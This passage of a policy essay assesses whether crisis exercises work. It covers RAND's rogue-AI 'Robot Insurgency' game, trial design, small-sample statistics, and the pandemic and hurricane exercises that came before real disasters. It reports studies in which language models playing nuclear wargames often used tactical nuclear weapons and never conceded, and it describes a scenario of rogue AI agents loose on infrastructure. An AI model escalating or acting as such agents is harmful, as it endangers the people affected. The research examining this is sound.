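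Designers can reply that a good debrief limits the problem. A reminder that the game speeds up technology, as in Intelligence Rising, is better than nothing, but players still have to guess how much to discount what they felt. In a stronger debrief, facilitators would list the scenario's main assumptions, give the best argument against each, and ask players which of their recommendations they would still make if that assumption were false.

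Varied scenarios also help, though perhaps less than they seem to, because a player who attends one session experiences only one scenario. All of RAND's published scenarios involve serious disruption, so even someone who played several would never see an alarming report turn out to be wrong. Organisers could add a scenario in which a faulty software update is mistaken for a rogue AI, and an aggressive response causes most of the damage.

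Organisers could also measure persuasion directly. Before the session, players would estimate the chance of several events, such as an AI escaping or someone using AI to design a virus. Organisers would then randomly assign each player to an exercise about one of those events and ask for the estimates again afterwards. If each group raised its estimate mainly for the event it had just played, the choice of script would be influencing what officials fear. Organisers would still have to check whether the experts had given some groups better evidence than others.

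### A feasible trial

A trial of what participants learn could use the same approach. If 240 officials volunteered, organisers could randomly assign half to a two-hour exercise and half to a two-hour briefing with the same facts and experts. Groups of 12 would require 20 sessions, far fewer than RAND has already run. Letting the briefing group play the exercise after the study should make it easier to recruit volunteers.

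Six months later, each official would spend 40 minutes alone on several short crises, deciding whom to call, what to find out first and which steps to take or delay. None of the crises should repeat the one they played. *The RETAIN Simulation-Based Serious Game* describes a study of a board game for health workers in which 30 people answered the same resuscitation scenario before and after playing, so familiarity alone could have improved their answers. At least one crisis in the AI trial should have an ordinary cause, so that officials who have only learned to suspect AI lose marks. Lawyers and incident responders would write the marking scheme beforehand, and the markers would not know who had attended which session.

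The trial could detect only a fairly large effect. People in the same discussion tend to pick up the same ideas, so 12 players in one room provide less information than 12 players in separate rooms. If 30% of the officials drop out and 5% of the variation in scores comes from differences between groups, the remaining 168 people provide about as much information as 123 independent ones. That gives the trial a good chance of detecting a difference of roughly half a standard deviation, which would move an average official from the 50th percentile to about the 69th. A smaller benefit might still be worth having, but detecting it would take more sessions.

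If the exercise group and the briefing group scored about the same, agencies could use briefings to teach and keep exercises for building contacts or finding gaps in plans. The most worrying result would be if the exercise group were more confident but no more accurate, because its members might act faster on a wrong answer.

To find out whether organisations perform better, organisers would have to assign whole offices to either the exercise or the briefing, then compare how the offices handled an unannounced functional exercise. This would also avoid the problem in Manchester, where trained staff helped untrained colleagues in the comparison group. The trial would need dozens of offices, so a government would probably have to build it into an exercise programme it was already paying for.

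## Does behaviour in a game predict behaviour in a crisis?

Even a trial like that would only show how offices perform in another exercise. Whether they would perform the same way in a real emergency is a question of external validity, or how far a result from a game holds outside it. Researchers cannot collect enough real AI crises to settle this by comparison, but they can list the ways an exercise differs from a crisis and work out how each difference is likely to affect the players.

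Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022) argue in *Wargaming for International Relations research* that wargames have high ecological validity, meaning that behaviour in them closely mirrors behaviour in the real world. They say players are more absorbed in the problem than survey respondents and more often resemble real decision-makers. Players also debate in groups, as real committees do, and face the consequences of their own choices. Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, considers this a major contribution but points out that a game can be more realistic than a survey without being realistic enough to show what officials would do. RAND's fixed script also means that players don't face the consequences of their choices.

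### How a session differs from a crisis

The most obvious difference between a game and a crisis is that players don't have to live with the consequences of their decisions. A player who orders a data centre disconnected will not have to face the families of hospital patients or a lawsuit. Tecott thinks it is a leap to assume that players would behave like policymakers who believed millions of lives depended on their decisions. Players can still become absorbed in a game. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) quotes the nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling, who recalled that players came to see a game as "either real or as one that could be real". But an absorbed player can still know that the game will end at a set time.

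League and Dawson (2026) write in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that games also give players a strong bias towards action. RAND's facilitator asks every group for a recommendation, whereas a real committee can put off a decision and may have good reasons to. The exercises therefore probably overstate how readily officials would order drastic measures.

Exercises also compress time. Robot Insurgency covers a week in two hours, so players can't reconsider a decision overnight, and lawyers don't have a day to find the right statute. Players could therefore do worse or better than they would in a real crisis. A real committee would have staff working overnight on unresolved questions, but its members might be making their twentieth decision on four hours' sleep. Only a much longer exercise could show how their judgement held up on the fifth day.

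Many players are stand-ins for the officials who would handle a real crisis. In Robot Insurgency, analysts outnumbered current and former officials by about two to one. Stand-ins have no department to protect, and even a former deputy secretary may not know what the current President would accept.

Communications work perfectly in a conference room, so an exercise that doesn't simulate communication failures makes a government look readier than it is. Only one of the four Robot Insurgency groups pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised telecommunications, perhaps because people seldom think of a problem they are not having. A real Principals Committee might still meet in one room, but it would struggle to reach companies and foreign governments. Organisers could easily simulate this difficulty by sending every outside message through a runner who sometimes arrives late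 or not at all.

The lesson can also be built into the scenario, as in Robot Insurgency, where the second briefing confirms that the agents are loose. Tecott raises the broader problem that players may behave differently after a different chain of events. RAND could test how much the results depend on the premise by rerunning the exercise with the same deaths and damage, but attributing them to a criminal gang using ordinary malicious software. If players still asked for a list of vulnerable infrastructure, the case for making one would not depend on rogue AI.

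The people running a session can also influence it. Tecott notes that referees often work in a hurry, out of sight and with their own teaching goals, and sometimes push a game towards the outcome they want. An organiser who hopes officials will leave worried about escalation has a reason to let a small clash grow. RAND's format removes most of this power, but the facilitator can still influence the discussion. RAND could test for this by rotating facilitators among similar groups and checking whether the recommendations changed with the facilitator.

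After the session, analysts choose what to report. The Robot Insurgency report by Smith and colleagues contains no transcripts, so readers cannot tell what the analysts left out. Such a report is probably more likely to include a striking remark than half an hour of dull agreement. Officials may need confidentiality to speak freely, but RAND could protect it and still publish answers to a few questions fixed in advance, such as whether each group asked for China's help.

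### Do sponsors influence the results?

RAND paid for Robot Insurgency from its operating income and gifts. Smith and colleagues name eight donors, including Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Longview, Founders Pledge and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. They say that RAND started the research independently and that its donors "have no influence over research findings or recommendations".

There is no particular reason to doubt this statement, and many organisers of AI exercises disclose less. But donors can affect what the public learns without changing any findings, because they choose which subjects to support. Open Philanthropy and Tallinn have long funded work on catastrophic risks from AI. If donors with that concern pay for many exercises, there will be many honest reports on how officials respond to rogue AI and perhaps few on how they respond to a false alarm about it. A reader who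 counted the reports might conclude that rogue AI was more likely than a false alarm.

Goldblum and Reddie (2023) warn in *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming* that the staff who decide the outcomes of moves could, in the worst case, steer a game towards a result that justifies a programme the sponsor wants to create or keep. RAND's format leaves little room for this, so the choice of scenario is a bigger concern in its games.

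Sponsors with an interest in the subject are hard to avoid in such a small field. Open Philanthropy also funds one of the researchers behind a sceptical study of AI players. Sandia National Laboratories, which works for the US agency responsible for nuclear warheads, helped build a game about whether new kinds of warhead make nuclear war more likely. Dismissing all this work would leave very little research. It would be more useful if a funder who thinks fears of rogue AI are exaggerated paid for a few runs of RAND's script, with its own facilitators and note-takers. If the reports from those runs agreed with RAND's, it would matter much less who had paid for RAND's.

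### How much can four runs establish?

All four Robot Insurgency groups wanted a back channel to Beijing. If a share *p* of all similar groups would ask for one, the chance that four independent groups all do so is *p*⁴, which equals 0.05 when *p* is about 0.47. So if fewer than 47% of similar groups would make the request, we would see four out of four less than one time in 20. This 47% is the one-sided 95% lower bound for that share.

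Four groups can therefore all make a request that slightly more than half of all groups would never make. The lower bound on the share of groups that would make it rises with more runs, as the table shows, but a single dissenting group lowers it considerably.

| Number of groups | Lower bound if every group makes the choice | Lower bound if all but one do |
|---|---|---|
| 4, as in Robot Insurgency | 47% | 25% |
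| 6, as in Two Moonshots | 61% | 42% |
| 10, as in Viral Uplift | 74% | 61% |
| 59 | 95% | 92% |

Points that only one group raised are even harder to interpret. One of the four groups mentioned compromised telecommunications. By the same kind of calculation, the true share of groups that would do so could be anywhere from about 1% to 75%. RAND's four runs are too few to show whether most groups would raise the issue or this one was unusual.

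These figures are generous because they rest on the assumption that each group is an independent, random draw from the officials who might face the crisis. RAND invited its players, partly on recommendation, and many of them probably read the same reports and know one another. If the four groups therefore provided only as much information as two independent ones, the lower bound for a unanimous choice would fall from 47% to 22%. Counting the 50 players separately would not help, because players in the same room influence one another.

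The bound also applies only to similar groups playing the same game. Even if 59 groups all made the same choice, that would not show that 95% of real committees would make it in a crisis, because every group would have played with the same script, invented stakes and reliable phone lines.

### Exploration or experiment?

A small sample matters less if the purpose of a game is to discover possibilities. Schelling's best-known argument for games was that nobody, however clever, can list the things that would never occur to them. Another player may think of one of those things. If a single group notices the telecommunications problem, planners can add it to their list, whether 1% or 75% of groups would have noticed it.

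*Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* (Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, 2022) associates this exploratory tradition with Peter Perla and Robert Rubel, two leading writers on wargaming. Exploratory games are mainly meant to examine a complicated situation and give insight to their sponsors, organisers and players. Goldblum and Reddie accept that one-off games are useful for this, but object to treating a single playing as evidence of what usually happens, since it shows only one possible future and there is nothing to compare it with.

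In *Next-generation wargames* (2018), Reddie, Goldblum and colleagues proposed instead that researchers use cheap digital games to collect large amounts of data from human players, which other researchers could then try to reproduce. In an experimental wargame, organisers run two or more versions that differ in one respect and randomly assign players to them. Letchford and colleagues add that the rules should not favour the answer the researchers expect, and that the game should record players' actions automatically where possible. They admit that the game also has to be simple enough for researchers to identify what caused a change in behaviour, so it loses much of the realism that makes a good political game convincing.

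Lin-Greenberg and colleagues recommend that researchers run original games and study the records of old ones, but they think games are better for explaining events than for predicting them. Tecott finds this too cautious. If researchers learn from repeated experiments what makes players escalate, they should be somewhat better at predicting escalation.

Tecott is right if the prediction is about a difference rather than an exact rate. Suppose 60% of groups in a game want to mobilise against China when they cannot trace an attack, and 30% do when they have a tool to trace it. The percentages in a real crisis could be quite different, because officials may be more cautious when soldiers' lives are at stake, but the tool might still reduce the pressure to mobilise.

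### What 115 teams did in a nuclear crisis

Schneider and colleagues ran such a game with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear power in a territorial dispute with an equally strong neighbour. Both countries used computer networks to control their nuclear weapons. The researchers randomly assigned each team an exploit (a secret way to attack the neighbour's network), a vulnerability in its own network, both or neither.

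The exploit was more dangerous than the vulnerability because it made teams overconfident and encouraged aggressive campaigns against the neighbour's nuclear forces. Many scholars had expected vulnerability to be the greater danger, because a government that feared losing control of its weapons might use them first. Vulnerable teams instead tended to protect themselves by letting lower-ranking commanders launch weapons or by automating the launch, which could make an accidental war more likely.

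Unlike four runs of an exercise, an experiment like this can correct a theory, because the teams without an exploit show what players would have done anyway. A similar design would suit AI crises. RAND could tell some groups that they have a reliable way to disable the rogue agents and see whether this makes them reckless about the risk of also disabling hospitals and power stations.

The game also provides some evidence on whether using stand-ins for officials affects the results. In the second and more intense of its two scenarios, 81% of teams with a nuclear expert and 82% of teams without one put their forces on alert. But only 58% of teams with an expert used cyber exploits, compared with 80% of the others. Six of the 48 teams with an expert used nuclear weapons, compared with three of the 49 without, a difference too small to mean much. Experts were not assigned at random, and with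 so many comparisons a few differences will appear by chance. Still, the figures suggest that replacing officials with analysts could change some of RAND's findings and leave others much the same.

In the milder scenario, older teams went on nuclear alert more often. Eleven of the 23 teams with an average age of at least 50 did so, compared with two of the 13 teams in their twenties. In the more intense scenario, most teams in every age group went on alert. One plausible reading is that the choice of players matters most when the situation is ambiguous. If so, stand-ins would be a bigger problem in an exercise that opens with a doubtful report from an AI laboratory than in one that opens with 26 deaths.

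In the nuclear game, each team played alone and nobody determined the effects of its moves, according to the archive record, *International Crisis Stability War Game*. This limited the game because the neighbour could not take advantage of a mistake or offer a deal.

SIGNAL, which Sandia helped to build, has live opponents and clear consequences, but its players have less connection to government. Reddie and Goldblum (2023), in *Evidence of the unthinkable*, analysed 425 games, each with three players competing over a map of imaginary countries. Some players came from a university laboratory and others from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for money. In 216 games, the two nuclear powers had ordinary nuclear weapons, low-yield ones and weapons that disable electronics. In the other 209, they had only the ordinary ones.

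Reddie and Goldblum also put similar situations to people in a survey. Both the survey and the game suggested that people would use smaller nuclear weapons in place of larger ones. The survey also suggested that the additional weapons made escalation more likely, but this effect was smaller in the game. The game's result is not necessarily the more accurate one, because the two methods differed in more than realism. But if moving from a questionnaire to a game can weaken an effect, moving from a game to a real crisis might weaken it again or even reverse it.

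Researchers have not settled how far ordinary players can stand in for experts. Slides from ISODARCO (2024), an international school on disarmament, list "elite" versus "non-elite" play as an open question.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes an experiment from early 2023 in which people with at least ten years' experience in national security played crisis games, knowing different amounts about a rival power's use of AI. The rival's level of AI had no observable effect on their strategy. This gives exercise designers reason to doubt that adding AI to a crisis must change players' strategy. But the games may have been unable to detect a modest effect, or the players may not yet have known how to judge a rival with better AI.

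### Can AI players supply the missing runs?

Running one scenario with 59 groups of 12 would take 708 busy officials. Language models could play it 59 times overnight, and researchers could then change one sentence of the script and repeat the whole set. Replacing officials with models is useful only if the models behave enough like them.

In an early test, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, with three OpenAI models in a simulated crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. Teams first chose a response and set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the scenario, the President then used the weapon regardless of their recommendations, it misfired and killed members of China's maritime militia, and the teams had to respond again. The models played the same game separately, each writing the discussion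 for a whole team.

The models' choices broadly overlapped with the experts', but newer models did not match them more closely. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The models also made more aggressive choices when the simulated discussions were set to run longer.

The strongest evidence against replacing human runs with simulated ones is that changing the players' personalities made no significant difference. Lamparth and colleagues told the models that everyone on a team was a strict pacifist or, in other games, an aggressive sociopath. The simulated players also kept up what the researchers called a "farcical harmony", seldom disagreeing even when instructed to. The main reason to repeat an exercise is that different people may see the crisis differently, and eighty simulated teams do not provide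 that variety when their members' personalities have so little effect.

These models are old, and Lamparth and colleagues expected more capable ones to hold better discussions. Tests in the CIA's Snow Globe project offer some support for this. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* reports that a small model, Mistral 7B, kept leaning towards diplomacy even when its assigned character should not have. GPT-3.5 did so less, and the project team found that larger models often portrayed characters more faithfully.

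Snow Globe can run whole games automatically, but its designers say they are not trying to replicate human specialists. In April 2025 they gave six human players AI assistants, with characters such as Pacifist, Aggressor and Strategist, to help them respond to a fictional geopolitical crisis. Three-quarters of those who answered a survey, apparently three people out of four, said their assistant had suggested a course of action they had not considered. This is slight evidence that AI can usefully widen the range of options human players discuss.

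### Why did the AI players use nuclear weapons?

More recent experiments let models play against each other. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers through 21 games and 329 turns. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The choices ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

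Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 much more likely to use tactical nuclear weapons, which it did in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the rest of the scenario.

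The game's rules also influenced the results. GPT-5.2 twice ended up in an all-out nuclear war, partly by chance. Both times it had chosen a less extreme action, and a random "accident" in the game raised that choice to the maximum.

League and Dawson expected similar results when they set up a border dispute between two AI-controlled nuclear powers, Red and Blue. In the first version, the countries avoided war, although there were some nuclear demonstrations. The researchers then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the countries again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, the researchers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

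This suggests that the goal, rather than a fixed tendency to escalate, may explain much of the AI players' behaviour. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their game also differed from Payne's in at least two ways, since their players initially had no set goals and could describe any move instead of picking from a menu. They say they do not know which difference mattered.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, favour an explanation based on the models' training data. Public writing on nuclear strategy contains a lot about threats and resolve and comparatively little about accepting defeat or ending a war. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on others believing them, while officials' private doubts seldom reach the training data.

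The two explanations can both be true. A model may have learned from its reading to use threats to pursue a goal, but do so only when a game gives it one. AI players are well suited to testing this because the question is about their own behaviour. Researchers could run four versions of the game, with and without a set goal and with and without a menu, several hundred times each. They could then repeat the runs with models given extra material on de-escalation.

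Games between language models may not show how people would behave in a crisis. Panda and Reddie argue that these games provide data on language models, and that treating them as a substitute for human wargames is a category error. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, likewise argues that abstract games between models give limited insight into real escalation. It favours more concrete scenarios that draw on human exercises and aim to explore rather than predict.

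Panda and Reddie's objection is strong but does not rule out every use. If AI players reliably did what human groups did, researchers could use them to forecast human play without believing that the two think alike. But nobody has shown that they do, and Payne also says that AI simulation needs calibrating against known patterns of human reasoning. League and Dawson give a separate reason to put AI in wargames. Governments are increasingly likely to consult AI systems in a crisis, so a realistic game should include them as advisers. RAND could give half its groups an AI adviser and see whether those groups were quicker to blame China.

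### More runs do not remove a shared bias

Running a game many times with AI players reduces random error but not a bias that every run shares, so it can make a wrong answer look precise. Suppose 40% of real committees would order a shutdown in a certain crisis, but AI players order it 70% of the time. After 100 games, a researcher would report about 70%, give or take nine percentage points. After 10,000 games, the margin would shrink to about one point, but the estimate would still be about 30 points too high.

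Using several companies' models would help only if their biases differed. Payne's three models behaved differently in many ways, but none ever made a concession. Their roughly 650 choices are not fully independent evidence, because all three models chose from the same menu of options and were probably trained on many of the same books on strategy.

In exercises about AI crises, a new model playing the game may also have been trained on RAND's published findings. If it proposes a back channel to Beijing, it could be repeating the human players' idea, and a researcher who counted the proposal as independent support would be counting the same four groups again.

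Runs with human players can share a bias too. Every group that plays Robot Insurgency learns that the agents are real, and running hundreds more groups would not correct the bias this introduces. The remedy for both kinds of player is to vary what the runs have in common, including the script, the organiser and the source of the players.

RAND could test AI players fairly easily by having them predict what the next human group will do and sealing the predictions before the session. It could then compare them with a simple forecast that the new group will do what most earlier groups did. If the AI players could not beat that forecast over 20 or 30 sessions, there would be little reason to trust thousands of their games as a substitute for more officials. If they could, designers might use them to choose which versions of a scenario to run with human players, who are scarce.

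Such a test would still compare one game with another. Snow Globe's developers have connected it to a database of 496 historical crises, which researchers could in principle use to test whether AI players make the decisions that real governments made. However, a model trained on accounts of the Cuban Missile Crisis could simply reproduce what happened, even if the countries' names were changed. Researchers would learn more from crises that happened after the model's training ended, although they might have to wait years to collect enough of them.

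## Did exercises improve the response to earlier disasters?

Disasters have sometimes followed soon after an exercise about a similar event. Officials rehearsed a catastrophic hurricane in New Orleans the year before Katrina, and the British and American governments each rehearsed an influenza pandemic in the four years before COVID-19. Each exercise revealed weaknesses that the disaster later exposed. Officials fixed some of them in time, but the most serious ones mostly remained.

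### Hurricane Pam and the missing buses

In July 2004 more than 300 people from federal, state, local and voluntary agencies spent about a week planning for Hurricane Pam, an invented storm that flooded New Orleans. In the scenario, the storm killed 67,000 people and left 200,000 to 300,000 needing evacuation afterward. Louisiana had first asked FEMA to pay for such planning in 2000 and received no answer, according to *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the Senate homeland security committee's report on Katrina. When the money came, the planners had six weeks, which was too little time to write a plan and then test it, so they held the exercise first and wrote the plan from the discussions.

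FEMA thought the original proposal too expensive, and the state dropped six topics, including pre-storm evacuation. Witnesses told the committee that other plans and studies already covered evacuation. The contractor delivered a 120-page draft plan in August 2004, but FEMA postponed a follow-up session in September because it could not find $15,000 for travel, about 1% of what it eventually committed to the project.

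Transport planning resumed only in late July 2005. Participants then agreed that 600 buses and 1,200 drivers should be in place 50 hours before a hurricane arrived, to move people rescued from the water. They considered this planning less than 10% complete. New Orleans had reserved buses but did not have enough qualified drivers. When Katrina struck a month later, no level of government had arranged the 600 buses.

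Rescue crews did use a method from the workshops. They took people to the nearest dry ground, where somebody else was supposed to pick them up and drive them to a medical staging area. The crews saved thousands of people this way, but many then waited there for days without food or water because there was no transport. Workshop participants had recorded the gap in transport a month earlier.

The Senate committee nevertheless concluded that the exercise had improved the response. It relied partly on two people who had reason to think well of the project. Madhu Beriwal was president of the company that FEMA had paid to run the exercise, and Eric Tolbert, a former FEMA director of response, had found money for it. Tolbert said that without the exercise the response "would not have even gone as well as it did".

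Records from the time are more convincing. Early on 28 August, the day before Katrina struck, night staff at FEMA's coordination centre reported that they had searched the draft plan and found federal tasks that nobody had yet dealt with. Rescuers also brought people to two of the three medical staging areas that the workshops had proposed. The exercise therefore probably helped, as Manchester's rehearsed casualty plan probably did after the 2017 bombing. It is harder to say how much it helped, because doctors facing full hospitals might have set up similar staging areas without a plan. The committee formally found in *Hurricane Katrina* that officials had "some success" in using the drafts but had neglected many of the exercise's warnings.

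### Eight lessons out of 22

Exercise Cygnus, in October 2016, tested how Britain would cope with a severe influenza pandemic. More than 950 people took part over three days, with four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis centre. The scenario began in the seventh week of a pandemic that affected up to half the population and caused 200,000 to 400,000 deaths. The evaluators concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities were not sufficient for such an emergency and listed 22 detailed lessons. One lesson concerned how much support hospitals would need from the social care system if they discharged patients into it to free beds.

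By June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete, according to *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the public inquiry into COVID-19. The figure comes from a government tracking table that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) released. Officials had fully addressed eight lessons and partly addressed six, and were still working on the other eight. There seems to be no count from before the pandemic, but because the table dates from several months into it, the government had probably completed at most eight lessons when the virus arrived. Scotland had done better, with eight of the 22 incomplete at that point, including the fitting of protective masks and the expansion of social care.

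The health department (DHSC) gave a more favourable account. Its *Annex A about Exercise Cygnus* states that the government had accepted all 22 recommendations and acted on every one. This is compatible with Hallett's figure, because a department can act on a recommendation without finishing the work.

Even the labels in the tracking table need some care, as four of the lessons show.

| Lesson | Status in June 2020 | What officials had done |
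|---|---|---|
| Do more work on how overwhelmed hospitals would choose whom to treat | Complete | Written an internal briefing paper; the guidance for hospitals was still in development in November 2019 |
| Examine staff absence | Complete | Reviewed important sectors and drafted a checklist for businesses, but paused work on sharing it |
| Hold meetings of the four UK nations' health ministers and chief medical officers | Complete | Included the meetings in influenza planning; ministers were by then holding them because of COVID-19 |
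| Develop the strategy for using antiviral drugs | Ongoing | Built a stockpile and made plans, which they keep under continual review |

"Complete" is a generous label for the internal briefing paper, because a hospital could not have used it to decide which patients to treat. "Ongoing" may be too harsh for the antiviral strategy, since officials would never finish a plan they meant to keep reviewing. The count of eight is therefore only a rough measure of readiness. A better measure would be what each change allowed people to do that they could not do before, such as whether a ward manager now had instructions to follow.

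At least one fix prompted by an exercise was used in a later crisis. After Cygnus, officials drafted a Pandemic Influenza Bill containing emergency legal powers, and it became the starting point for the Coronavirus Act 2020. Having a draft ready probably saved time when ministers had little to spare. But a small team of officials can draft a bill, while expanding social care takes money, buildings and thousands of staff. Officials had repeatedly flagged the need to expand it without solving the problem.

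### Crimson Contagion ran out of time

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran the Crimson Contagion exercise series between January and August 2019. It began with discussions and ended with a four-day functional exercise involving 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals. In the scenario, a new influenza virus spread from China, made 110 million Americans ill and killed 586,000 of them, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Government Exercise Warned of Pandemic Last Year* (2020).

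HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) describes many of the problems that arose in the COVID-19 response in spring 2020. In the exercise, HHS was supposed to lead the response but had no way to assign tasks to other departments. It would have needed more than $10 billion in new funding immediately to buy vaccines and other supplies. American factories could not make enough masks, needles or vaccines, and other countries would have been competing for imports. States did not know how to ask the federal government for supplies, and they closed schools at different times, which confused participants.

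Similar problems appeared during COVID-19. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, interviewed officials from ten states and six FEMA regions for *Biodefense After-Action Findings and COVID-19 Response Revealed Opportunities to Strengthen Preparedness* (2021). Officials in eight of the states and five of the regions described poor coordination between public health and emergency management, particularly over supplies.

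According to HuffPost, The New York Times judged that the Trump administration had done little about many of the lessons. HHS and FEMA officials told GAO that the pandemic had begun before they could act on them. This is a reasonable defence for not making the expensive changes. Little more than four months passed between the end of the exercise and the first known cluster of cases in Wuhan, which was not enough time to build a mask industry, though HHS could perhaps have written a one-page procedure for states requesting supplies.

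GAO counted 74 exercises on biological threats involving several federal agencies between 2009 and 2019. It examined 19 after-action reports, 11 from exercises and eight from real outbreaks, and found 155 problems that crossed agency boundaries. About two-thirds concerned coordinating the response or managing information. Such problems recurred throughout the decade, so lack of time does not explain the failure to fix them.

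This recurrence is good evidence that the repairs were inadequate overall, but GAO did not check whether agencies had fixed each problem. The categories are also so broad that if an agency solved one coordination problem and found a different one in its next exercise, the two would look like the same failure in a table.

### Rehearsing the wrong disease

Hallett concluded that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The difference between influenza and a coronavirus mattered less than Cygnus's failure to test how to stop a virus early. Participants had no chance to do so because the scenario began in the seventh week, when the virus was already widespread. Ministers later acknowledged that the exercise was not designed to find ways of preventing widespread transmission (Parallel Parliament, *Tuesday 20th October 2020*, 2020). No British exercise before COVID-19 tested mass contact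 tracing or a lockdown.

But Britain had also rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak. Exercise Alice, held eight months before Cygnus, concerned Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS). Its scenario began with three patients and grew to 50 confirmed cases and 650 possible contacts. Participants discussed quarantine, and their 12 actions included a plan to increase testing, a briefing on South Korea's 2015 MERS outbreak, and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation.

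The health department never assigned the 12 actions to anyone. It did not complete the South Korean briefing or the quarantine plan, and nobody there combined the two exercises to ask how Britain might stop a new disease on the scale of the Cygnus outbreak. Officials had rehearsed with the right kind of virus and come close to asking the right question, but they did not follow it up.

South Korea had meanwhile expanded its isolation facilities and laboratory network after a MERS outbreak in which it quarantined about 17,000 people. It detected and isolated COVID-19 cases quickly in January 2020. A real outbreak may make it much easier to find money for laboratories than an exercise does, although the two countries differed in many other ways.

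Crimson Contagion also concerned influenza, yet most of its main findings applied to COVID-19 almost unchanged. In either pandemic, a government needs to know who is in charge, who pays and where masks will come from. Findings about organisations seem to apply to a different disease better than findings about how to fight the disease. An AI exercise's finding about who may order a shutdown could likewise apply to AI systems other than the one in its scenario.

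Preparing for an unrelated emergency can also help. Operation Yellowhammer, Britain's planning for leaving the European Union without a deal, took staff away from pandemic work. But Oliver Dowden, then a Cabinet Office minister, told the inquiry that it had made the country "match fit" for COVID-19 by adding about 15,000 staff whom the government could redeploy. Hallett also heard that it had improved officials' knowledge of supply chains and increased stocks of critical medicines. Dowden was defending his own department's decisions, but others can check the increases in staff and medicines.

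### Why repairs fail

People who set aside three days for an exercise can find a weakness in that time. Fixing it may take years, and the work competes with their other duties.

No one was responsible for carrying out the actions from Exercise Alice, but assigning responsibility did not guarantee success. The government created a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to act on the lessons of Exercise Cygnus, and a ministerial committee was supposed to supervise it. The committee did not meet again after February 2017, and the board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, said the board's existence had reassured him that "essentially everything was in hand". An inactive board may be worse than none if a minister relies on it and asks no further questions.

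The board's work was due in early 2018, but by January 2020 it was two years late. A senior official had warned in August 2017 that the health department was not committing enough resources. Yellowhammer made the delay worse, though Hallett found that the board would have missed its deadline anyway.

Such interruptions are normal, as at least 32 emergencies since 2009 had made the Cabinet Office change its priorities. A repair schedule that assumes several quiet years is therefore unrealistic. Planners could protect a few staff from reassignment, or choose in advance two or three repairs that must continue during any emergency.

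Lessons were also lost because ministers and officials changed frequently. During Cygnus, participants relied on colleagues' memories of the 2009 swine flu pandemic instead of consulting the written plans, which works only while those colleagues remain in their jobs. Records were unreliable too. GAO could obtain detailed information on only 42 of the 74 American exercises. In some cases, the agency involved had written no after-action report or could no longer find it. In others, nobody could identify who had the authority to release the report.

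Secrecy kept lessons from people who could have used them. England's Local Government Association obtained the Cygnus report only after another organisation went to court in 2020, and did not learn of Exercise Alice until 2022. Its chief executive, Mark Lloyd, said that knowing about the possible need for quarantine would have changed local planning. Private care home providers could not learn from Cygnus either, although they would have had to take many of the discharged patients. HHS restricted the Crimson Contagion report to people who needed to know, and released it in September 2020 after a freedom of information request.

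Governments have good reasons to hide some weaknesses from terrorists or hostile states. The case for secrecy is much weaker for a natural pandemic, because there is no adversary who could use a list of hospitals without enough beds. Officials could also remove the few sensitive details and publish the rest.

Hallett recommended that British governments publish a report within three months of each exercise and an action plan within six months, with the plan naming the body responsible for each step. She also called for a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years. In its June 2025 update, the UK Government (2025) marked her recommendation for regular reports on preparedness as closed, but not her recommendations to hold exercises and publish their lessons.

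These deadlines would have helped after Cygnus, which took place more than three years before COVID-19, but would have been too slow after Crimson Contagion, whose action plan would have been due in February 2020. Organisers should therefore separate fixes that need a budget from those that take only an afternoon. They can correct a wrong telephone number or an unclear form the week after the exercise, without waiting for the report.

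### Why these cases cannot settle the question

Nobody can observe how New Orleans would have coped with Katrina without the Hurricane Pam exercise. Comparing it with a city that held no exercise would not help much, because officials tend to rehearse where they expect the worst disasters. A city that rehearsed might do badly because it faced a worse storm, or do well because it already had better planners.

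It is also hard to know what the exercises added to existing knowledge. FEMA had published a study in 2002 showing that about 100,000 people in the New Orleans area had no transport of their own. The problem was therefore known before the Hurricane Pam exercise, though the exercise may have made it more vivid and brought the responsible people together. Hallett similarly found that the same problems kept coming up in British exercises between 2003 and 2016, and concluded that Britain would have been far better prepared if governments had acted on them. That is very plausible, but it is an argument for fixing the problems, which governments could have done with fewer exercises.

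Failures also attract more attention than successes. Suppose that 20 of every 100 emergencies become national disasters without an exercise, and that rehearsing reduces this to 10. If there are 100 rehearsed and 100 unrehearsed emergencies, investigators will study 30 disasters. In 10 of these they will find an exercise whose lessons officials had not properly applied. They will not study the 10 disasters that exercises prevented. Someone who read only the investigations could easily conclude that exercises do nothing, although in this example they halve the risk.

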